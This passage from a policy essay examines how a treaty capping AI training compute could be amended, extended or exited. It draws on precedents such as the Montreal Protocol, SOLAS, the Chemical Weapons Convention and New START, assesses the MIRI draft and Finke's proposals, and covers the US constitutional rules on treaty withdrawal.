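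### The default rule

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets every party help negotiate an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. Accepting usually requires going through domestic approval again. If states A and B accept a lower training cap and C does not, A and B owe each other the lower cap, while C can keep training at the old one. Few legislatures would restrict their own developers on those terms, so A and B would probably wait for C. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

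Under many older treaties, an amendment entered into force once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. This worked badly in shipping, according to *Conventions*, an account by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. As more states joined a treaty, amending it came to require more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. In 1974 they instead wrote a new convention that included all the changes.

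### Framework conventions and annexes

Governments can agree on general duties first and add protocols with specific limits later. They signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in 1985, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention Handbook* (2018) records that the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The convention gave the protocol's negotiators a secretariat, regular meetings and shared research, which probably saved time.

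But each protocol needs its own ratifications, which held up the Kyoto Protocol for more than seven years, and any state can stay out by doing nothing. For an AI agreement, a framework could be a good way to add new subjects, such as a cap after some years of reporting. It would be far too slow for updating a number unless the protocol had its own faster procedure for such changes.

That faster rule usually applies to an annex, where drafters put lists, numbers and technical standards. For example, the convention on trade in endangered species lists protected species in appendices. Two-thirds of the parties voting at a conference can add a species, and the change binds all parties ninety days later except those that enter a reservation in that time. Scher and colleagues kept their thresholds in the main articles to make the draft more concrete, but they expect that a real agreement might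 put such details elsewhere. Moving a number to an annex makes it easier to change only if the treaty gives the annex an easier amendment rule than the articles.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

The 1974 *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS) made a government's silence on a change to the technical annex count as acceptance rather than refusal. An enlarged Maritime Safety Committee adopts the change by a two-thirds majority of the governments voting. The change then counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if two-thirds of the committee agree. Objections block it only if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

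A government that objects can opt out of the change even if the others go ahead. Other governments can delay applying it for up to a year. The rule does not cover the convention's articles. Under the text reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), amendments to the articles still bind only the governments that accept them. States that join later must accept the convention as amended.

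Changes now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, according to the IMO. Some have been substantial. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to create a new security regime for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and brought into force in July 2004.

Tacit acceptance with individual opt-outs suits AI reporting forms and testing methods better than it suits a training cap. In shipping, a government gains little by exempting its ships from a new safety rule, because other countries can detain those ships in port. But a government that exempted its AI developers from a lower training cap would give them a lead over developers elsewhere.

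The objection rule would also need changing. If drafters set the threshold for blocking a change at half the world's AI compute instead of half its shipping tonnage, the United States could block any change alone but China could not, and China would be unlikely to accept that. Even eighteen months would be too long to wait to change a cap if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

### Binding adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

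The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on the chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party. The *Montreal Protocol* requires that a proposal reach the parties at least six months before their meeting. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal.

In 1987, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave large economies more weight. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. The parties appear never to have needed a vote, although the possibility of one may have made consensus easier to reach.

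An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties, unless they choose another date. No state can opt out, so one that rejects the new limit can only leave the protocol. The parties agreed on the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The adjustments of 7 December 1995 also took about eight months, entering into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

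Legislatures had ratified a plan to halve the use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the century, but the 1990 adjustments required an end to nearly all use by 2000. This is the strongest precedent for a compute cap that a body of governments can lower. However, industry was already developing substitutes for the gases, and a compute cap would not have that advantage.

The adjustment power cannot add new chemicals. To cover the refrigerants known as HFCs, the parties had to adopt the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, which took effect in January 2019 only for states that had ratified it. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, Kigali also extended the adjustment power to the numbers that express how strongly each gas warms the climate. A legislature that approves such a clause is voting to hand over one more kind of decision.

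### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. A majority of all the parties must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Changes to the lists of chemicals and to most administrative and technical parts of the annexes follow a simpler procedure.

Any party can propose a change. The director-general of the inspecting organisation evaluates it within sixty days, and the Executive Council, a group of forty-one states, makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within ninety days, the change is approved. If even one party objects, the change goes to a conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after the director-general announces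 it, with no right to opt out.

Governments first used this procedure to extend the lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents in October 2018. Russia objected to the council's recommendation and made its own proposal. The conference approved versions of both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

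Parties to an AI treaty could easily argue for months about whether a new FLOP threshold is a "technical" change. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that argument for its lists of chemicals by stating that all changes to them follow the simpler procedure. The drafters of an AI treaty could include the same rule for thresholds. Even so, changing a threshold could well take longer than the twenty months it took to add Novichok agents, which were a small, well-defined group of weapons that hardly any company had a commercial reason to make.

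### Opting out of the Health Regulations

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations set out how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, can amend them, and an amendment binds every state that does not reject it in time. States originally had eighteen months to reject an amendment. In 2022 the Assembly cut this to ten months for later amendments, and cut the wait before they enter into force from twenty-four months to twelve. Four states rejected the shorter deadlines, including the Netherlands, which apparently did so because its parliamentary procedure could not finish in time.

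The Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the amendments entered into force two months later.

The Biden administration had joined the consensus, but on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the Trump administration rejected the amendments, arguing that they would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. Neither accepting the amendments by silence nor rejecting them required a vote in Congress.

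The opt-out worked as its designers intended, because the amendments took effect for most countries but were not binding on the United States. That compromise is acceptable for outbreak reports, which are useful even if some countries follow older rules. A cap on AI training would be of little use to China if the United States had left it by sending a letter. The long opt-out window was also a risk because it stayed open through an election.

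| Design | Who decides | Deadline | Who can escape | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Each state, by ratifying | None | Any state that does not ratify | 16 months (Montreal); over 7 years (Kyoto) |
| Endangered species lists | Two-thirds of parties voting | 90 days | States that enter a reservation | 90 days after the vote |
| SOLAS annex | Two-thirds of a committee, then silence | One to two years | States that object | 18 to 24 months |
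| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups | Six months after notice | Nobody, short of leaving | About 8 months |
| Chemical weapons lists | Executive Council and silence, or the conference | 90 days to object, then 180 days | Nobody, short of leaving | 20 months (nerve agents) |
| Health Regulations | Health Assembly, then silence | 10 months to reject | States that reject in time | Over 15 months (2024 amendments) |

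### Who could change the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would allow much faster changes than any of these treaties. Its Article III sets up a technical body under a director-general, whom an Executive Council appoints and can dismiss. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. If inaction "poses a security risk", the director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. To last beyond thirty days, the change needs the council's approval, which either member can veto.

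Thirty days is enough time for the two governments to examine evidence of a sudden breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. The power is hardly necessary for gradual progress, because even if progress is threefold each year, a fixed cap loses only about 9 percent of its strength in a month.

The wording leaves several gaps. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member can cancel an emergency change on the first day. Nothing stops the director-general from reissuing the same change on day thirty-one. The emergency power is not limited to lowering thresholds, although the reference to a security risk suggests that this is its purpose. The draft also lists restricted research as a subject of emergency changes but not of ordinary technical changes.

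Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement itself. It must send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and they can recommend amendments too, but an amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. States outside the council don't vote on the amendment or ratify it, and they have no right to opt out. If Japan joined the initial version, the United States and China could together rewrite Japan's obligations.

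Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and they argue that a small council can act quickly. But a veto protects a threshold only if leaving it unchanged is safe. If algorithms keep improving despite the draft's limits on research, the cap would become less effective every month that the United States and China were deadlocked, and the member with the stronger developers might be content with that.

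### What other parties' constitutions allow

International law permits all this, since the parties would agree to the amendment rule when they ratified. Nearly every state has already accepted something similar in the UN Charter, which obliges members to carry out binding decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. Lowering a threshold looks much like one of those decisions, but rewriting the agreement's articles is more like amending the Charter itself. That requires ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including the Security Council's five permanent members, so the great powers cannot do it by themselves.

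The Dutch constitution expressly allows a treaty to give legislative powers to an international body. Dutch law also exempts changes to annexes that merely carry out a treaty from parliamentary approval, unless parliament has reserved the right to approve them. Parliament could reserve that right when it approved an AI agreement, and would have good reason to if a cap had large effects on companies.

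German courts distinguish between developing a treaty and transforming it. In 2001 the constitutional court allowed the government to agree to a new NATO strategy without a parliamentary vote, because the strategy stayed within the programme that parliament had approved. Lowering a number inside a stated range would probably be allowed on the same grounds, while using Article XIV's power to rewrite the agreement might not. In its 2016 ruling on the CETA trade agreement, the same court called for democratic control over the committee that manages the agreement, and suggested that EU governments act in it only by unanimous decision.

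For agreements that the EU joins, Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Council of the EU decide, without the European Parliament's consent, how the EU votes in a treaty body. That would be fast, but the EU would have no vote in a treaty body made up of the United States and China. China's law on treaties applies the same procedure to amending an agreement as to concluding one. China might therefore have to send a formal amendment to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but probably not a decision about thresholds that the original text had authorised.

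If a country's implementing act sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, its legislature must amend the act whenever the agreement's cap changes. British shipping law avoids this problem by letting ministers write regulations that refer to the current version of an international rule, so that the domestic rule changes with it.

Senators would have reason to resist a similar arrangement in the United States. New START let a US-Russian commission change the treaty's protocol without a new ratification, but only if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations, as a lower FLOP cap plainly would. In 1996, governments revised the regional limits in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The Clinton administration first wanted to accept the change without the Senate's approval, but the Senate insisted on a vote and approved the revision 100 to 0.

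### The objection from democratic control

A legislature that approves a training cap of 10^24 FLOP has weighed the effects of that limit. If officials abroad later reduce it to 10^22, they can shut down businesses and research that the legislators meant to leave alone, and voters cannot remove those officials. A lower cap would have unusually severe consequences under the MIRI draft, which presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence and allows sanctions or even force in response.

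The leading American case arose from the Montreal Protocol. The parties had agreed to end most use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but they could exempt "critical" uses. They adopted decisions on the exemptions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that let growers keep using the chemical. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it believed the rule allowed more new production than the parties' decisions did.

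In NRDC v. EPA (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. The judges reasoned that if the parties' decisions counted as American law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional problems. The court avoided these by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments can enforce through negotiation but not in American courts.

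The ruling is narrower than opponents of international bodies sometimes suggest. It concerned decisions about exemptions, not the protocol's formal adjustments, which the Clean Air Act treats as part of the protocol. Nor did it hold that such a delegation is always unconstitutional. If the protocol comes to require a faster phase-out, the Act requires the EPA to issue a faster schedule after public comment, which turns the international limit into domestic law.

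Congress could use the same method for a compute cap. A developer that ignored the new number would be breaking an American regulation, and could challenge it in an American court. The method is slow because public comment and review usually take many months. Agencies can skip the comment period for good cause, but even then a thirty-day emergency limit might expire before the rule took effect. Until it did, the United States would be in breach of the agreement if a company kept training.

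Supporters of flexible treaties have three main replies to the democratic objection, and each has a cost.

A legislature can approve a range instead of a single number, so that it knows the strictest cap officials could impose. American courts generally accept delegation to a domestic agency if Congress supplies a guiding principle, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission by 6 votes to 3. A numerical range should make a delegation even easier to defend. But officials may eventually reach the bottom of the range and need new approval to go lower. A range from 10^24 down to 10^22 FLOP would last a little over four years if the cap fell threefold each year, about two and a half years if it fell sixfold, and two years if it fell tenfold.

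Notice periods let legislators object before a change takes effect, as Congress could during the sixty-day review of the Iran deal. But Congress has limited power to block a change, because since a 1983 Supreme Court decision it can overrule an agency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A sixty-day wait also prevents a quick response to an AI breakthrough, unless the treaty includes a separate emergency power.

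Opt-outs leave each state the most control but are the least suitable for a cap. A possible compromise is to let either leading power block a discretionary change for everyone, rather than exempt only itself. Neither could then gain an advantage by refusing a change.

### A sample clause for a compute cap

The most useful part of a better design may be a schedule in the treaty itself. The original Montreal Protocol already required successive cuts on fixed dates, so most of its reductions needed no further decision. A compute cap could similarly start at 10^24 FLOP on the day of signature and fall to a third of its previous value on each anniversary:

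| Time since signature | Cap in the annex |
|---|---|
| Day of signature | 10^24 FLOP |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Four years | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Later | 10^22 FLOP, unless the parties ratify a new range |

The schedule would run during ratification, although the cap would bind nobody until entry into force. A treaty that took three years to enter into force would begin at 3.7 × 10^22, the figure that holds capability constant at a threefold rate. Legislators would see the whole schedule before voting, so they would not be delegating the cuts to anyone. A deadlock between the United States and China would also have a different result, because the cap would keep falling unless they agreed to change it.

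The true rate could easily be faster or slower than threefold, so the parties would still need some discretion:

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect | New domestic approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled yearly cut | Nobody; it is in the annex | Each anniversary of signature | No |
| Faster cut, no lower than 10^22 FLOP | The United States, China and a majority of the other parties | 90 days after notice to governments and legislatures | No, if the implementing act covers the range |
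| Pause in the cuts, or a rise to no more than 10^24 FLOP | The same parties | 180 days after notice | No, if the implementing act covers the range |
| Emergency cut of up to tenfold, no lower than 10^22 FLOP | Director-general | At once, for 30 days, and only once on the same evidence | No, but domestic law must authorise a temporary order |
| New reporting form or method of counting FLOP | Technical body, unless a third of the parties object | 90 days after notice; a state may delay for one year | No |
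| Cap outside the range, limits on research, or new voting rules | All parties, by negotiating an amendment | After ratification | Yes |

Raising the cap takes longer than lowering it because the parties can reverse a mistaken cut but not the training and release of a model. For the same reason, the emergency power can only lower the cap. A training run already under way would have to stop, but its developer should face no penalty for computation that was lawful at the time.

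Implementing acts would have to be as flexible as the treaty. In the United States, Congress would authorise an agency to enforce any cap the agreement set between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and to issue temporary orders in an emergency. Other countries would need an equivalent, such as the moving references in British shipping law, which refer to a convention as amended over time. The treaty would enter into force more slowly because legislatures would have to approve the flexible parts in advance.

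The floor of 10^22 FLOP is a political choice. A lower floor would let the cap keep up with faster progress for longer, but the cap would start to restrict universities and small companies that had no part in the original bargain. Even a cap of 10^22 FLOP would be hard to enforce without inspecting small clusters, which could perform that much computation within weeks. Parliaments should probably decide for themselves whether to lower the cap any further.

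## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

A legislature that cannot vote on every later change to a cap may still accept the cap if the agreement has an end date or lets the country leave. Most treaties have at least one of these. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 percent of a random sample of agreements let a party withdraw and 19 percent let it temporarily set aside particular duties. Only 13, about 6 percent, had neither kind of clause and no time limit. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term.

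A treaty without a withdrawal clause is hard to leave lawfully. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Otherwise a state needs the consent of all the other parties, or one of a few narrow grounds, such as a serious breach by another party.

An easy exit makes an agreement less risky to approve, but it makes the other side's promise less reliable. An American senator might want the United States to be able to leave an AI cap within a month while China has to wait three years, but a treaty normally gives both countries the same terms.

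The evidence suggests that states care about the second effect. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements existed. They were also more likely to sign if they had already accepted similar withdrawal clauses, perhaps because the same officials advise on many treaties and prefer wording they know. The study mostly measured signature, so it is weaker evidence about how legislatures vote.

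### What earlier treaties provide

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight treaties or treaty families to find out how an AI agreement might end.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) and New START (2010), on nuclear weapons | 15 years, extendable by five at a time; 10 years, extendable once by up to five | Six months; three months |
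| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, or later if nobody gave notice | Two years, after which the treaty ended for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then as the parties decided | Three months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer for a state at war |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months |
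| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 12 months, but not in the first three years |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987), on ozone | No end date | 12 months, but not in the first four years |

None of these treaties ends when the parties achieve a stated goal. Most of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so this condition seldom stops a state from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

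### When should a cap relax?

Most supporters of a cap on training compute want to lift it eventually, unlike supporters of a ban on germ weapons. Finke therefore looked for a "relaxation condition", an event or finding after which the parties would raise the limit, perhaps in several steps.

The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, while some states outside it have a much smaller but real ability to develop advanced AI. It also assumes that no party can remotely switch off another's chips and that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

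Finke graded seven conditions against four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether development has become safe, even when companies try to game it. It is verifiable if nobody can dispute whether the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. Finke weighted accuracy most heavily, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

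| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents for some time | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
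| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, but concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. A few years without incidents under a cap would show little about what would happen if it were removed.

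"Preparedness" covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that governments could write into a treaty. Finke considers asking a council of experts, requiring mathematical proof that a system is safe, or requiring that researchers be able to fully explain a model's outputs. Resistance to misuse is easier to measure, but the results can change quickly. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an input that drew harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

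Finke recommends postponing the choice of a test for relaxing the agreement, because the right test is unknown. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

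The best argument for this design is that governments could sign before settling a scientific question that experts still dispute, and the restrictions would apply while they worked on it. The Vienna Convention on ozone also left the hard questions for later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime.

The agreement's weak point is that it ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise, which gives the state most eager to resume training the strongest position. That state could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Developers who expected this could buy chips and prepare training runs in the final year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the five years would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, and developers would be free to do much larger runs.

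Finke suggests that the next phase could begin with the agreement of only some of the parties. Another solution would be to keep the old cap until the parties agreed to replace it, but legislators attracted by the five-year limit might then feel cheated.

### Renewal as a second ratification

A fixed term makes an agreement easier to approve only if legislators believe the agreement might end. If renewal needs another vote in every legislature, the agreement has to pass all its veto points again. In the earlier example, ten independent approvals had about a 35 percent chance of all succeeding, so the chance of winning all ten votes twice is about 12 percent. That estimate is too pessimistic for an agreement that has worked well, since legislators who approved it once have some reason to do so again. But a new majority, or a new quarrel between the United States and China, could defeat a renewal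 for reasons unrelated to AI.

President Biden could extend New START for five years in 2021 without another Senate vote because the original text allowed one extension, and the Senate had consented to that option when it approved the treaty in 2010. Russian law did require a vote, and both houses of parliament approved the extension on 27 January, a day after the two presidents agreed on it. It took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

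President Trump's first administration had held out for a broader agreement, which left Biden sixteen days from his inauguration to the expiry date. He could hardly have won over sixty-seven senators in that time. The Russian vote was no obstacle because parliament did what the president wanted. China's Standing Committee would probably do the same.

New START allowed no second extension. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Finke also records, and the two governments had concluded no replacement. New binding limits would need fresh approval, so the extension only postponed a second ratification by five years.

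Other agreements have used different rules:

- In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely at a conference, as its text allowed, without new votes in their legislatures. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain promises, including one to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996.
- In 2014 Congress passed a law to keep a nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea in force for two more years.
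- A similar agreement with Japan continued automatically in July 2018, after its thirty-year term, because neither government had given notice to end it.

Automatic continuation would suit a reporting agreement, since a state that found the reports useless could still give notice of withdrawal. For a cap, it may be better for the original approval to authorise an extension with a stated maximum length. Legislators would then know the longest period they were approving, and a delay in one parliament could not end the cap by accident.

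### Four months' notice or twelve

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, the agreement has no end date. A state may leave after extraordinary events, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face sanctions, sabotage or military attack if it tried to develop superintelligence.

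Data on earlier treaties support the longer period. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined notice periods in 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. According to Peacock and colleagues, the study found longer periods where states had more incentive to cheat, as they would under a training cap. Finke's four months is at the 28th percentile of that sample, so most of the agreements require more notice.

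Finke chose a notice period of four months because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to train at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest developers have finished a major facility in about four months, so a party with a longer notice period might still be bound while the outsider caught up. The best argument for short notice is that a frightened government would otherwise break the agreement secretly, while a lawful exit at least warns everyone. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

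The case for the MIRI draft rests on how quickly a departing state could act. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at half speed would exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. If a state could leave with its chips, the other parties would have to prepare for it to start a large training run the day after its notice expired, and might start their own. Finke's notice period is based on the time an outsider needs to build a data centre, but a leading party would already have many.

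Removing the chips may not solve this problem in practice, because a government that left for fear of falling behind would be the least likely to give up its hardware. It might expel the inspectors and keep the chips, leaving the other parties to accept this or use force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest alternatives such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them.

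They also concede that their exit terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. This would make approval harder, because senators would have to accept that leaving meant surrendering much of the country's AI industry, whereas the United States could leave New START in three months with its missiles intact. The promise would be more credible to China for the same reason, if China believed that the United States would keep it.

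A compromise would combine 12 months' notice with continued inspections and no duty to surrender chips. The other parties could suspend their own obligations on the day the state left. They would lose the protection that the MIRI draft seeks, but they would have a year's warning in which to negotiate.

Notice periods also give governments time to change their minds, and a twelve-month period is more likely than a four-month one to include an election. According to Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), a state can revoke its notice before the notice takes effect. South Africa and the Gambia both did so after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court.

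### Who decides to leave

The Paris Agreement slows withdrawal but US law does not, and the United States has left the agreement twice and rejoined it once without a vote in Congress. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. Because the agreement imposes a three-year waiting period and a year's notice, the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, one day after the election he lost. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again after 107 days outside the agreement. Trump gave notice once more in January 2025, and the country left a year later.

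Once the waiting period ends, later presidents can withdraw from the agreement. The United States could also leave an AI agreement with a similar clause twice in six years. Companies planning data centres would have to guess the result of each election, and China would have little reason to dismantle anything permanently.

The US Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). President McKinley acted alone in ending parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland in 1899, and this later became the norm. Supporters of this power compare it to dismissing officials, which a president can often do even though the Senate approved their appointment. Opponents reply that treaties, like statutes, are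 part of the supreme law of the land, and that a president cannot repeal a statute.

Until recently, presidents claimed the power to leave a treaty only if Congress had not forbidden it. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration notified the other parties in 2020 without giving Congress that notice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then argued that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all, because the power belonged to the president alone. Such opinions normally guide the executive branch but do not bind courts or Congress.

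Congress took the opposite position in December 2023 with Section 1250A of the annual defence act. It forbids the president to suspend or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

No court has decided which side is right. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts may now be more willing to rule when a president defies a statute, but a plaintiff must first show a specific personal injury. A court that heard such a case would uphold the president only if his power was exclusive, and judges examine that claim with caution.

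AI developers might be able to show an injury more easily than members of Congress, since withdrawal from an agreement could affect the developers' contracts and investments. But companies harmed by the agreement would welcome withdrawal, so a lawsuit would probably depend on a firm that had profited from the restrictions, such as a supplier of monitoring equipment.

Legislatures elsewhere sometimes have firmer control over withdrawal. Helfer notes that Moldova's constitution gives parliament the power to end treaties, and Estonia's gives parliament that power over several important kinds of treaty. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament to give notice of leaving the EU, because leaving would remove rights in domestic law. That reasoning might not apply to an AI agreement that bound only the state. China's 1990 treaty law requires the same procedure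 for withdrawing from a treaty as for concluding one, but that is a weak safeguard when the same party leadership controls both decisions.

### A lock on an AI agreement

Congress could try to attach a restriction on withdrawal like Section 1250A when it approves an AI agreement. For an Article II treaty, the Senate could put the restriction in the resolution of ratification, or both houses could include it in the implementing act. If both houses approved the agreement, one bill could contain both the approval and the restriction. A future president might still ignore the restriction, relying on the 2020 opinion, and other governments would probably treat the notice of withdrawal as valid under international law.

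A domestic statute that does not depend on the agreement would be more reliable, because its reporting duty, or even its cap, would still apply after a president decided to leave. The MIRI draft would also unintentionally make withdrawal harder, because a president who wanted to leave lawfully would have to take chips from private companies and would almost certainly need legislation and money from Congress to do so.

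Whether a lock on withdrawal makes approval harder depends on what legislators fear. It could win over members who worry that the next president will abandon the agreement after American companies have paid to comply. It could also encourage China to offer more. But opponents would argue that thirty-four senators could keep the country in a treaty that most Americans wanted to leave, unless both houses passed a law to end it. The president, whose support the agreement needs, might also object. The NATO example offers little guidance, because Congress added that lock seventy-four years after the alliance began, long after the Senate had approved the treaty.

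A state that leaves a treaty already suffers considerable political harm. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found that members of a treaty later ratify fewer agreements with a state that has withdrawn from it. That may deter a government that values cooperation in other fields, but one that believed it was losing an AI race would probably withdraw anyway.

A requirement that Congress approve withdrawal would be easier to defend if it were temporary. Congress could impose it for five years while allowing the president to suspend the cap at once if another party seriously breached it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already permits suspension in response to a serious breach, so the United States would not have to keep honouring a cap that China had openly broken. Suspected cheating is harder to handle, because a president looking for a way out could rely on secret intelligence that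 Congress had no time to check. The act could let the suspension lapse after sixty days unless both houses voted to continue it.
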